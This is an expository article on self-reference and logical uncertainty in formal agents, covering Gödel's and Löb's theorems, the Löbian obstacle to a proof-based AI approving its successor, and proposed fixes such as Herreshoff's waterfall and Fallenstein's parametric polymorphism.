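# Logical uncertainty and self-reference in formal agents: how a reasoner can reason about its own proofs and beliefs

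## What a formal theory can say about itself

The study of logical uncertainty and self-reference in formal agents draws on mathematical logic, probability theory and the theory of artificial intelligence. A formal agent is a reasoner with an exact mathematical definition, such as a program that searches for proofs and acts on the ones it finds. Two things limit what such an agent can conclude about its own proofs and degrees of belief. The first is that no consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can prove, in general, that its own theorems are true, as logicians showed between 1931 and 1955. The second is that no real reasoner has time to work out everything that follows from what it already knows. Since 2011, researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, have tried to design agents that cope with both limits.

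### Theories, codes and the sentence □φ

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference for which a machine can check whether any finite list of sentences is a correct proof. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. It also has an induction axiom for every formula: if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Below, T stands for any theory at least as strong as PA.

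PA's sentences are about numbers, but PA can prove things about proofs because proofs can be coded as numbers. Gödel gave every symbol a number and combined these so that each sentence and each proof has a single code number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the choice of code hardly matters, provided one can convert mechanically between expressions and codes. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation, and there is an arithmetical formula that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof of the sentence coded by the second. This formula can be used to write the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of φ", usually abbreviated □φ.

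If PA proves φ, then some number codes the proof, and PA can check by calculation that it does, so PA proves □φ. But if φ has no proof, no such calculation can show this, because it would have to check every number.

### The diagonal lemma

Self-reference enters through one lemma. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. The construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* needs nothing except the substitution of a number for a variable. Let B(x) be the formula "A holds of the code of whatever results from putting the number x into formula number x". B itself has a code number, k. Put k into B and call the resulting sentence D. Written out, D is: "A holds of the code of whatever results from putting k into formula number k". But formula number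 k is B, and putting k into B results in D. So D is true exactly when A holds of D's own code, and PA can verify the substitution.

The lemma gives only an equivalence. PA proves that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, but they are different strings of symbols with different codes. First-person glosses such as "I am not provable" are convenient, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that they suggest too much.

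### Four sentences

Four choices of the formula A(x) give the sentences on which the subject turns.

| Sentence | Gloss | Equivalence | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | "I am false" | λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝) | PA has no such sentence, because it has no formula for truth |
| Gödel's | "I am not provable" | G ↔ ¬□G | PA neither proves nor refutes it; it is true |
| Henkin's | "I am provable" | H ↔ □H | PA proves it |
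| Löb's | "If I am provable, then φ" | L ↔ (□L → φ) | PA proves it exactly when PA proves φ |

No consistent theory like PA can define truth for its own language. This is Tarski's theorem, and its proof by contradiction uses the liar paradox. If PA's language had a truth formula True(x), PA would prove True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence λ that PA proves equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝). PA would then also prove λ equivalent to True(⌜λ⌝), which is a contradiction. The lemma is proven, so if PA is consistent, no such formula exists. Ordinary English does contain the word "true", and how to treat the liar there is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) surveys the many rival treatments.

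Provability in PA, unlike truth, can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, so there is a Gödel sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by checking the proof, and ¬□G, by the equivalence, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA refuted G, it would prove □G although no proof of G exists, and □G would be a false claim that a number with a certain checkable property exists. Assuming that PA proves no false claims of this kind, it neither proves nor refutes G. G is then true, since it is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that PA leaves undecided as long as PA is consistent.

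It is harder to guess whether Henkin's sentence is provable, because neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Leon Henkin put the question to readers of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 1952, and Georg Kreisel replied the next year that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), reconstruct the argument with a simpler example that Henkin supplied. The example adds the clause "and x is not the number t" to the ordinary provability formula, with t chosen to code the sentence obtained by applying the new formula to t. That sentence contains the clause "t is not t", so PA refutes it. The new formula still picks out exactly the provable sentences, because the only sentence it excludes was not provable anyway.

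In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that formulas of this sort do not express provability, even when they hold of exactly the provable sentences. In 1955, Martin Löb listed conditions that any formula that properly expresses provability meets, and showed that, given these conditions, PA proves every sentence H for which it proves H ↔ □H. Henkin, who was the paper's anonymous referee, contributed the more general result now called Löb's theorem.

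### Löb's theorem and its proof

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states the conditions as follows, with "PA ⊢" for "PA proves":

- If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

The first condition is the proof-checking fact from above. The second is that PA proves that if an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is its consequent. The third is that PA proves the first condition.

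By Löb's theorem, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. To prove this, we assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ and take Löb's sentence L for φ. Each line below is a theorem of PA.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
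6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, from line 7 and line 1, since line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □L, from line 8 by the first condition.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses its assumption only at line 7, to get from "φ is provable" to "φ". The lines before that hold for every φ, true or false. If we replace provability with truth, this step needs no assumption, because the truth of φ always implies φ. The same argument would then prove any sentence. This is Curry's paradox, which is related to the liar paradox but doesn't need negation, and it is another way to see why PA cannot have a truth formula.

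Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question. If PA proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, so by the theorem it proves H. Löb's own sentence L is equivalent to □φ → φ, a sentence that does not refer to itself. The converse of line 6 also holds, because φ implies L, so PA proves that L is provable exactly when φ is. Substituting this into line 1 gives the equivalence.

PA can also prove a formalized version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this principle to the basic logic of a "necessarily" operator gives the system GL, named for Gödel and Löb. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that, among statements written with □ and the ordinary connectives, GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability. GL is decidable, unlike PA, so a computer can settle many questions about self-referential sentences that look hard in arithmetic.

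### Consistency and self-trust

Let φ be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Since PA refutes ⊥, the sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it holds for every consistent theory T whose provability formula meets the three conditions. There is also no sentence that a consistent PA can prove to be unprovable in PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so proving that one sentence has no proof would establish consistency.

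The theorem depends on these conditions. Rosser used a formula for "there is a proof of φ, and no proof of its negation has a smaller code". If PA is consistent, this formula applies to exactly the provable sentences, yet PA proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. The theorem does not settle whether anyone can know that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA.

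For an agent that relies on proofs, the important sentences are those of the soundness schema, which contains □φ → φ for every sentence φ. PA cannot replace the schema with the single sentence "everything PA proves is true", because that would require a truth formula, which Tarski's theorem rules out. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ for exactly those φ that it already proves.

This is compatible with complete trust in each particular proof. For any given number p and sentence φ, PA proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code such a proof, PA proves φ outright, and if it does not, PA refutes the premise by calculation. In the discussion under *AI reflection problem*, a forum post about self-modifying AI, one participant makes this observation but explains that it does not help, because an agent that wants to endorse a modified version of itself needs the statement for every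 possible proof at once. For example, PA proves for each number p that p does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it does not prove the general statement that no number codes such a proof.

Anyone who believes that PA is sound can add its soundness schema as new axioms. The resulting theory is stronger than PA, but it still cannot prove its own soundness schema. If □ in the added schema instead refers to the enlarged theory itself, that theory is inconsistent. It proves □φ → φ for every φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves every φ.

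### What a reasoner has not yet worked out

Searching for proofs in PA would never settle Gödel's sentence or the statement that PA is consistent. A reasoner with limited time also faces sentences that PA does settle, but only after more work than the reasoner can do. For example, a short program would eventually print the digit of π in decimal place 10^100, and of the ten sentences from "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9", PA proves the correct one and refutes the rest. But nobody has run such a program that far or ever will. Someone who had to bet on the digit would sensibly give each possibility a probability of about one tenth.

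Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known, due to limited computation rather than missing evidence. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent it, because its rules give probability 1 to every logical consequence of what the reasoner is certain of, including the correct value of a digit of π that the reasoner has not computed. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this an assumption of logical omniscience and point out that game theory and Bayesian networks share it. A method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences has to drop this assumption while still keeping the probabilities from being arbitrary.

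A reasoner with degrees of belief also meets a second kind of self-reference. Whether □φ is true depends only on the axioms, whereas "this program gives φ a probability below one half at noon" is about one program at one time. The second statement is still a sentence of arithmetic, because running a program is a calculation, so the diagonal lemma yields a sentence χ equivalent to "the program gives χ a probability below one half at noon". χ is true if the program gives it a probability of 0.3 and false if the program gives it 0.8, so the probability is on the wrong side of one half in both cases. PA can leave Gödel's sentence undecided, but the program can't avoid the error this way because it must produce a number. χ itself is decidable, because running the program until noon shows whether it is true.

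At first it was unclear how much of Löb's theorem would carry over from proof to belief. In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, a forum post that Benja Fallenstein had published by August 2012, one commenter doubted that a system with probabilities would face any counterpart of the theorem, while another expected diagonal arguments to return in another form. Early work favored the second view. By 2014, Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

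### Where the research came from

The "Open Problem #1" of Fallenstein's title comes from a talk that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Yudkowsky asked how, given Löb's theorem, an AI could replace itself with a better one that believes at least as much mathematics. MIRI held its first small workshop on the problem in 2012. In March 2013 MIRI (2013) announced a second, along with an early result on probability and truth that it thought might offer a way around Löb's theorem, though nobody had yet explored this. The second workshop ran for three weeks that April. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it had 12 participants, only five of whom stayed throughout, and made the most progress on Paul Christiano's framework for defining truth, Patrick LaVictoire's work on cooperation between programs, and Fallenstein's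 approach to self-modifying systems. A one-week meeting of eight people in July, on logical omniscience and self-reflective agents, made less progress per day. The agenda that Soares and Fallenstein wrote the following year lists logical uncertainty among its main problems, along with Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can reason reliably about agents smarter than itself, named after the writer Vernor Vinge. Vingean reflection includes the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an agent has in proving that a successor with the same proof system will act only on truths.

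## An agent that must prove its successor safe

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the Löbian obstacle its standard form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They treat self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which a program builds a successor on its own hardware and hands control to it. Because most rewrites should leave most of the program unchanged, they looked for a design that approves successors of nearly the same design, which approve similar successors in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses "tile" more broadly, for any property that agents maintain over time.

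Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the obstacle to stop anyone from building AI, and they were not proposing an AI design. Their agents act only on formal proofs, which real agents are unlikely to do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), announcing a follow-up paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concedes this but defends proof as the best formal model then available of how an agent might reason abstractly about another agent.

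### Two registers

The paper's example is a world with two registers, each of which holds a number. The goal, G, is that the two numbers sum to 8 and multiply to 12, which only 2 and 6 do. Leaving everything as it was, written ∅, is harmless. Any other change carries a heavy penalty, so an agent that is unsure what an action will do should not take it. This leads to a simple rule:

Do b only if T proves: if b happens, then G or ∅.

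Safe(b) denotes the sentence after the colon. If b is "write 2 and 6", T proves Safe(b) by adding and multiplying. If the agent never finds a proof, it does nothing.

Now suppose the agent considers building a successor to write to the registers for it. The successor has the same goal, rule and theory T, and will take at most one action. In a harder problem, it might also have a faster processor or a better way of searching for proofs. Building the successor is an action like any other, so the parent needs a proof that building it leads to G or ∅. The natural argument is as follows.

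1. The successor does b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T.
2. So if the successor does b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. So if the successor does b, then G or ∅.
5. If the successor does nothing, then ∅.
6. So building the successor leads to G or ∅.

The parent gets lines 1 and 2 by reading the successor's program, and line 5 from its description of the world. Lines 4 and 6 are elementary logic. The problem is line 3, the step from "the successor proved it" to "it is true", which the parent needs for every action b that the successor might choose. Each of these steps is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a given b only if it already proves Safe(b). If T proved line 3 for every b, it would also prove every action safe, and the rule would no longer exclude anything.

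Writing 3 and 5 into registers that hold something else would be a bad action, because the numbers sum to 8 but multiply to 15, not 12. The successor would write them only if it had a proof in T that doing so leads to G or ∅. But T can also prove what the successor's program did and that 3 × 5 is not 12, so T would be inconsistent. The parent can follow this reasoning and prove that the successor will write 3 and 5 only if T is inconsistent, but it cannot prove that T is consistent.

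The people who built the parent may be sure that T is sound, but this doesn't help the parent. Levine explains in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that the hypothesis of Löb's theorem is about what a theory can prove about itself, not what we believe about it from outside.

The same trouble arises for agents described in terms of knowledge or belief instead of proof. S5, the most widely used logic of knowledge, has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that S5 also meets Löb's conditions, with "knows" in place of "proves". So if the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows every sentence, including the false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has the weaker axiom that an agent never believes a contradiction, but this is still enough to produce a contradiction. Defenders of S5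 and KD45 can reply that the languages of these logics contain no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about such sentences, so a logic without them is a poor model of people or of agents like them.

### Why the parent cannot just look

The parent could avoid line 3 by running the successor's program in advance. It would see the successor write 2 and 6 and could prove that this particular action is safe. But by then it would have done all of the successor's work and could have written the numbers itself.

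An agent usually builds a successor to do something the parent can't do, or can't do as quickly. According to MIRI, an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The Vingean principle therefore requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. For example, the programmers of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have said which move it would make in a hard position, since otherwise they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. They still had good reason to expect its moves to be strong. In the formal model, the principle means that the parent should reason about "every action b that the successor takes", as in lines 1 to 6, and not about an action it has worked out beforehand.

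Another suggestion is for the successor to submit each proof to the parent before acting on it. The parent can trust each proof it has checked, but it would have to check every proof for as long as the successor ran. If the agent modified itself, no parent would be left to check them.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a related limit on checking proposed updates one at a time. They show that no gate, meaning a program that always answers "accept" or "reject" for any proposed update, accepts exactly the updates that are improvements. Given any gate, they construct an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. The Löbian obstacle differs in two ways. First, the parent in the register example only has to avoid harm, not accept every improvement, and a gate can avoid harm by rejecting everything. Second,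 the successor that the parent fails to approve is a plain copy of the parent, not an update designed to defeat the parent's check.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-improving AI, treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, so it requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

### A successor with a weaker theory

Line 3 is not a problem if the successor uses a weaker theory than its parent. Let T+1 be T plus the soundness schema for T, which here consists of the axiom "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for each formula φ(n). A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, because line 3 follows from the parent's axioms.

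That successor, however, cannot approve another agent that uses T. For a longer line of descendants, the first agent needs a stronger theory. T+2 is T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. A parent that uses T+5 can approve a successor that uses T+4, which can approve one that uses T+3, until the fifth successor has only T.

Let T+ω be the theory that combines the axioms of all these theories. A parent that uses T+ω can prove the soundness schema of each T+n, since those sentences are axioms of T+(n+1). It can therefore approve a successor that uses T+1,000,000. By Löb's theorem, it can't approve one that uses T+ω. It also can't let the successor choose n later, because it would have to prove that all of the theories T+n are sound, which is the same as proving that T+ω is sound. The parent therefore has to pick a specific n, which is the number of further generations there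 can be.

Starting from a theory higher in the sequence doesn't change this. After T+ω come T+(ω+1), T+(ω+2) and many more, indexed by the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past the finite. The ordinals are well-ordered, so every nonempty collection of them has a smallest member. In an endless line of agents, each with a smaller index than its parent, the indices would have no smallest member. So every line ends after finitely many generations. A program that improves itself in many small steps would use up one generation with each rewrite.

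Each step down also loses some mathematics, as Goodstein sequences show. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The second writes the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps to reach 0.

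In 1944 Reuben Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. If we replace the base with ω at each stage, we get a sequence of ordinals. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Since ordinals cannot keep getting smaller forever, the sequence must reach 0. The same fact limits the generations of agents. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

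For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0, in principle by calculating it. PA can also prove that it has such a proof for every starting number. The axioms of PA+1 then imply that every sequence reaches 0. So a parent that uses PA+1 can prove Goodstein's theorem, but the successor it can approve, which uses PA, cannot. If a program takes a starting number and waits for its sequence to reach 0 before continuing, the parent can prove that the program will continue for every starting number, but the successor can't. Few practical tasks depend on Goodstein's theorem, but it is strange for a self-improving agent to know less mathematics after each improvement.

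### What a solution would have to do

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four requirements for a solution: indefinite tiling, reflective trust, naturalistic trust and coherent quantified belief. Indefinite tiling requires that an agent be able to approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on forever, without the agents' strength falling below some fixed level. This requirement rules out the descending hierarchy.

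Naturalistic trust is trust in other reasoners in the agent's environment. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that lacks this trust. It may perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. So it has to obtain the proof and check every line, although it knows in advance that each one will be correct. In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, Weaver gives the example of someone who wants to be sure that a spaceship won't blow up. This person has written a program, known to work correctly, to fill in the details of a proof. After the program succeeds, they still have to go through the whole proof by hand.

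Reflective trust is the same kind of trust directed at the agent's own reasoning. There may be a short proof that some procedure would produce a proof of A, while the proof of A is astronomically long. An agent that has only the short proof knows it could prove A but can't act on A.

Weaver points out a simple remedy for both examples, which is to change the rule so that a proof of □A permits whatever a proof of A permits. The agent still can't infer A, so this doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem.

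The remedy does not give coherent quantified belief. An agent that can prove "for every n, there is a proof of φ(n)" should also be able to prove "for every n, φ(n)". PA fails this test with Goodstein's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a theory that passes it, and Weaver proves that no consistent theory at least as strong as PA with a mechanically checkable list of axioms can do so. Let T be such a theory, and let φ(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that there is a proof of φ(n) for every n, by considering two cases. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation in T shows this. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). If T passed the test, it would also prove "for every n, φ(n)", which states that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove this.

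Weaver had come across a version of this puzzle in 2005, in a debate about predicativism. This is the view that sets have to be built up from below, so that we can't define a set by reference to a totality that already contains it. Logicians had long held that a predicativist could accept every ordinal below Γ0, but not Γ0 itself. In *Predicativity beyond Γ0*, Weaver argued against any such limit. If we can show that a rational actor would accept every statement in some set, the actor should be able to see this too, and then go beyond the set, for example by asserting that it is consistent. So the set can't have contained everything that the actor would accept. Avron, in *Poincaré–Weyl’s Predicativity* (2024), also rejected Γ0 as the limit, using a predicative set theory in which much larger ordinals are definable.

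Weaver listed several ways this objection might fail. The actor might not accept infinite sets, or the language might be unable to express consistency. The actor might also see that each statement has an acceptable proof and yet be unable to accept them all on that basis, though Weaver found it hard to imagine a plausible set of beliefs that would have this effect. An agent that acts only on proofs in T has this last problem.

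In *Nik Weaver's conceptualism and the correctness of the Schütte-Feferman analysis*, Koskensilta (2006) replied that we may know what an actor would accept because we hold a principle that the actor lacks. Koskensilta believes in measurable cardinals, infinite sets so large that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove they exist, and so believes that those axioms remain consistent when we add an axiom saying that such a set exists. It follows that Weaver would accept, for each number n, that n does not code a proof of a contradiction from the enlarged axioms, because each case can be checked by calculation. But it doesn't follow that Weaver would accept that the enlarged axioms are consistent. This is a good reply to the puzzle about reasoners in general, but it doesn't help the agent. The 2013 proof uses no outside principle. T itself proves that each of the statements is provable,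 but it still doesn't follow in T that all of them are true.

Weaver's 2013 paper adds a case, suggested by Cameron Freer, in which an agent can prove "A, or A is provable" but can't prove either half. This could happen if A follows from some unsettled conjecture, and the provability of A follows from the conjecture's negation. Either way, the action should be permitted, even under the original rule as we would intend it, but the agent has neither of the proofs that would let it act. We could add this case to the rule too, but Weaver concludes that there must be a principled way to broaden the conditions for action beyond accepting "A is provable" in place of A.

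## Proof systems that let an agent trust an equal

The descending hierarchy of theories runs out because it has a bottom, so an obvious idea is to use a sequence without one. Let T₀ be PA plus the soundness schema for T₁, let T₁ be PA plus the soundness schema for T₂, and so on forever. The diagonal lemma allows this, because a single formula can describe the axioms of all the theories. A parent that uses T₀ could approve a successor that uses T₁, which could approve one that uses T₂, and every generation would have at least PA.

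Every theory in this sequence is inconsistent. Let A be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves ⊥", and suppose that PA proved A. Each Tₙ contains PA, so each Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves ⊥. But Tₙ has the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves ⊥, then ⊥", so Tₙ would prove ⊥. This holds for every n, so A would be true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □A → A. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A, so every Tₙ proves ⊥.

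Another approach leaves the theory unchanged and extends Weaver's wider rule for action, so that a proof of Safe(b) with any finite number of boxes in front permits b. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the problems left open after a MIRI workshop, describes a case where this helps. An agent that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can conclude only that it once proved the theorem, but the wider rule lets it act on that conclusion.

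The wider rule doesn't help with successors, though. The parent can prove that if its successor does b, then T proves Safe(b) with some number of boxes in front, but it can't prove how many. Also, if T is sound, it proves □A only when it also proves A, so for an agent with unlimited time, the wider rule permits exactly the same actions as the old one. The wider rule saves work, but it doesn't make any more successors provably safe.

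Weaver also considered ignoring the boxes wherever they occur in a sentence, but this quickly goes wrong. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1. Without the references to proof, this theorem becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to claiming that PA is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's repaired sequence

Herreshoff found a way to keep the endless sequence by making each theory's trust in the next one conditional. The condition concerns ZF, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is much stronger than PA. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". Then Tₙ is PA plus the following axiom for every sentence φ, where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁:

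ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

For any particular n, ψ(n) is a claim about one number, which PA can check by calculation. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, the check always succeeds, so each Tₙ proves the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁ and each agent can approve the next, without end. MIRI researchers call this construction Marcello's waterfall.

The earlier argument for inconsistency no longer works, because it needed PA to prove that every theory in the sequence trusts the next. PA would now have to prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, which would mean proving that ZF is consistent, and PA can't do that.

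To show that T₀ is consistent, we first suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Some number k then codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. Since ψ(k) is false, the extra axioms of Tₖ are trivially true, so everything Tₖ proves is true. The extra axioms of Tₖ₋₁ follow from this, so everything Tₖ₋₁ proves is true as well. After k such steps, we find that everything T₀ proves is true, so T₀ is consistent. ZF can carry out this argument because it can define truth for sentences of arithmetic. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent".

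If T₀ were inconsistent, the proof of the contradiction could be checked in ZF, and ZF would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The same reasoning covers every Tₙ, because an inconsistent ZF would have proofs of contradictions with codes larger than any given n.

These theories are consistent but not sound. Let A now be "for every n, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose again that PA proves A. Then each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves ZF inconsistent. If ψ(n) is true, Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ and so proves ZF inconsistent. If ψ(n) is false, n codes a contradiction in ZF, and Tₙ proves ZF inconsistent by checking it. A holds in both cases, so PA proves □A → A and, by Löb's theorem, A. Every theory in the sequence therefore proves that ZF is inconsistent. An agent using one of them would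 approve a plan to put off an urgent task until a computer search found a contradiction in ZF.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates* replaces the theories' soundness schemas with truth predicates. The resulting system is also unsound, because it proves the negations of certain true sentences, and it may even be inconsistent. A reader of the post suggested changing ψ(n) to "no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction". With that change, only finitely many levels would matter if ZF were inconsistent.

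### The procrastination paradox

Suppose there is one agent for each moment in an endless future, and each of them can press a button. At least one of them has to press it, but it doesn't matter when. Each agent presses it unless it can prove that a later agent will.

Agent n uses Tₙ and trusts Tₙ₊₁. It can prove that agent n+1 will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. Since agent n trusts such proofs, it concludes that a later agent will press the button either way, and it does nothing. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that somebody will.

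This is a second way to see that Herreshoff's theories are unsound. It also shows that replacing ψ(n) with a cleverer condition could not fix the problem. In any infinite sequence of agents where each accepts everything the next one proves, the same argument leads every agent to a false conclusion.

In the discussion under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one commenter attributes the error to a missing base case. Each agent's conclusion depends on the next agent's, and the chain never reaches an agent who has to act. If there were a last moment, the last agent could not leave the button to anyone else, and the argument would fail. Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many ways of reasoning break down in them. Someone replied that even in the infinite case, a person can see immediately that the only way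 to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal system that lacks this insight does not capture something about human reasoning.

One could also avoid the paradox by valuing later events less and less, so that the far future hardly matters. The post expresses uncertainty about this approach because it would mean that, for some time t, a wonderful civilization that died at t would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

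*Vingean Reflection* mentions a variant of Herreshoff's sequence, the consistency waterfall, in which agents don't procrastinate. Each theory proves that the next is consistent, but not that everything the next proves is true. This is enough for goals such as "nobody ever overwrites this file". If Tₙ₊₁ proved this and somebody did overwrite the file, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove that they had, and would be inconsistent. But a consistent theory can falsely prove that somebody will press a button one day, because however long the button goes unpressed, somebody could still press it later. Agent n can't rely on agent n+1's proof that the button will be pressed, so it presses the button itself.

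### Counting down with κ

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included in their 2013 paper, doesn't need a sequence of theories. All the agents use one theory, here called Tκ. Its language is that of PA plus a constant, κ, which stands for some natural number without the axioms fixing which one. For every formula φ(κ), Tκ has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

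where □ stands for provability in Tκ itself. If κ is positive and Tκ proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1. The formula can also contain other variables, so one axiom can cover every possible action.

We can prove by induction that Tκ is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails, so all the theorems of Tκ are true. Suppose that all the theorems are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms state that if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This follows from our assumption, so the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true for n + 1. In logicians' terms, this is an induction over standard models, each consisting of the ordinary numbers and a value for κ.

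Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the axiom never gives □φ → φ without conditions. If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom gives "if κ > 0, then □φ → φ", but Tκ can't prove that κ > 0, since its theorems must also be true when κ is 0. The theorem still doesn't apply if the condition is built into φ, because each use of trust lowers κ by one. From a proof of "if κ > 0, then φ", the axiom gives only the weaker sentence "if κ > 1, then φ".

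An agent can tolerate this if its goal shrinks at the same rate. Its rule is to do b only if Tκ proves that b causes no harm now or in the next κ steps. Suppose it considers building a successor that has the same rule and theory and will act at the next step. The parent can reason in Tκ as follows.

1. Building the successor causes no harm now. If κ = 0, there is nothing more to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will do b only if Tκ proves that b causes no harm at the time or in the κ steps after it.
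3. By the axiom, b causes no harm at the time or in the κ − 1 steps after it.
4. The successor's own step and the κ − 1 steps after it make κ steps.
5. So building the successor causes no harm now or in the next κ steps.

Line 5 is what the rule requires. The successor can approve its own successor by the same proof, and this can continue forever without any loss of strength. The parent proves that no harm will occur for κ steps. We know from outside that its theorems are true for every value of κ, so we can conclude that no harm will ever occur.

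These agents don't procrastinate. With this kind of goal, an agent may leave the button to its successor only if it can prove that somebody will press it within κ steps. This must also hold when κ is 0, which means pressing the button now.

### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

A 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares adapted the idea to a setting that uses models of set theory for the counting, and called this model polymorphism. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in software in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL stands for higher-order logic. It is also the name of a popular family of proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

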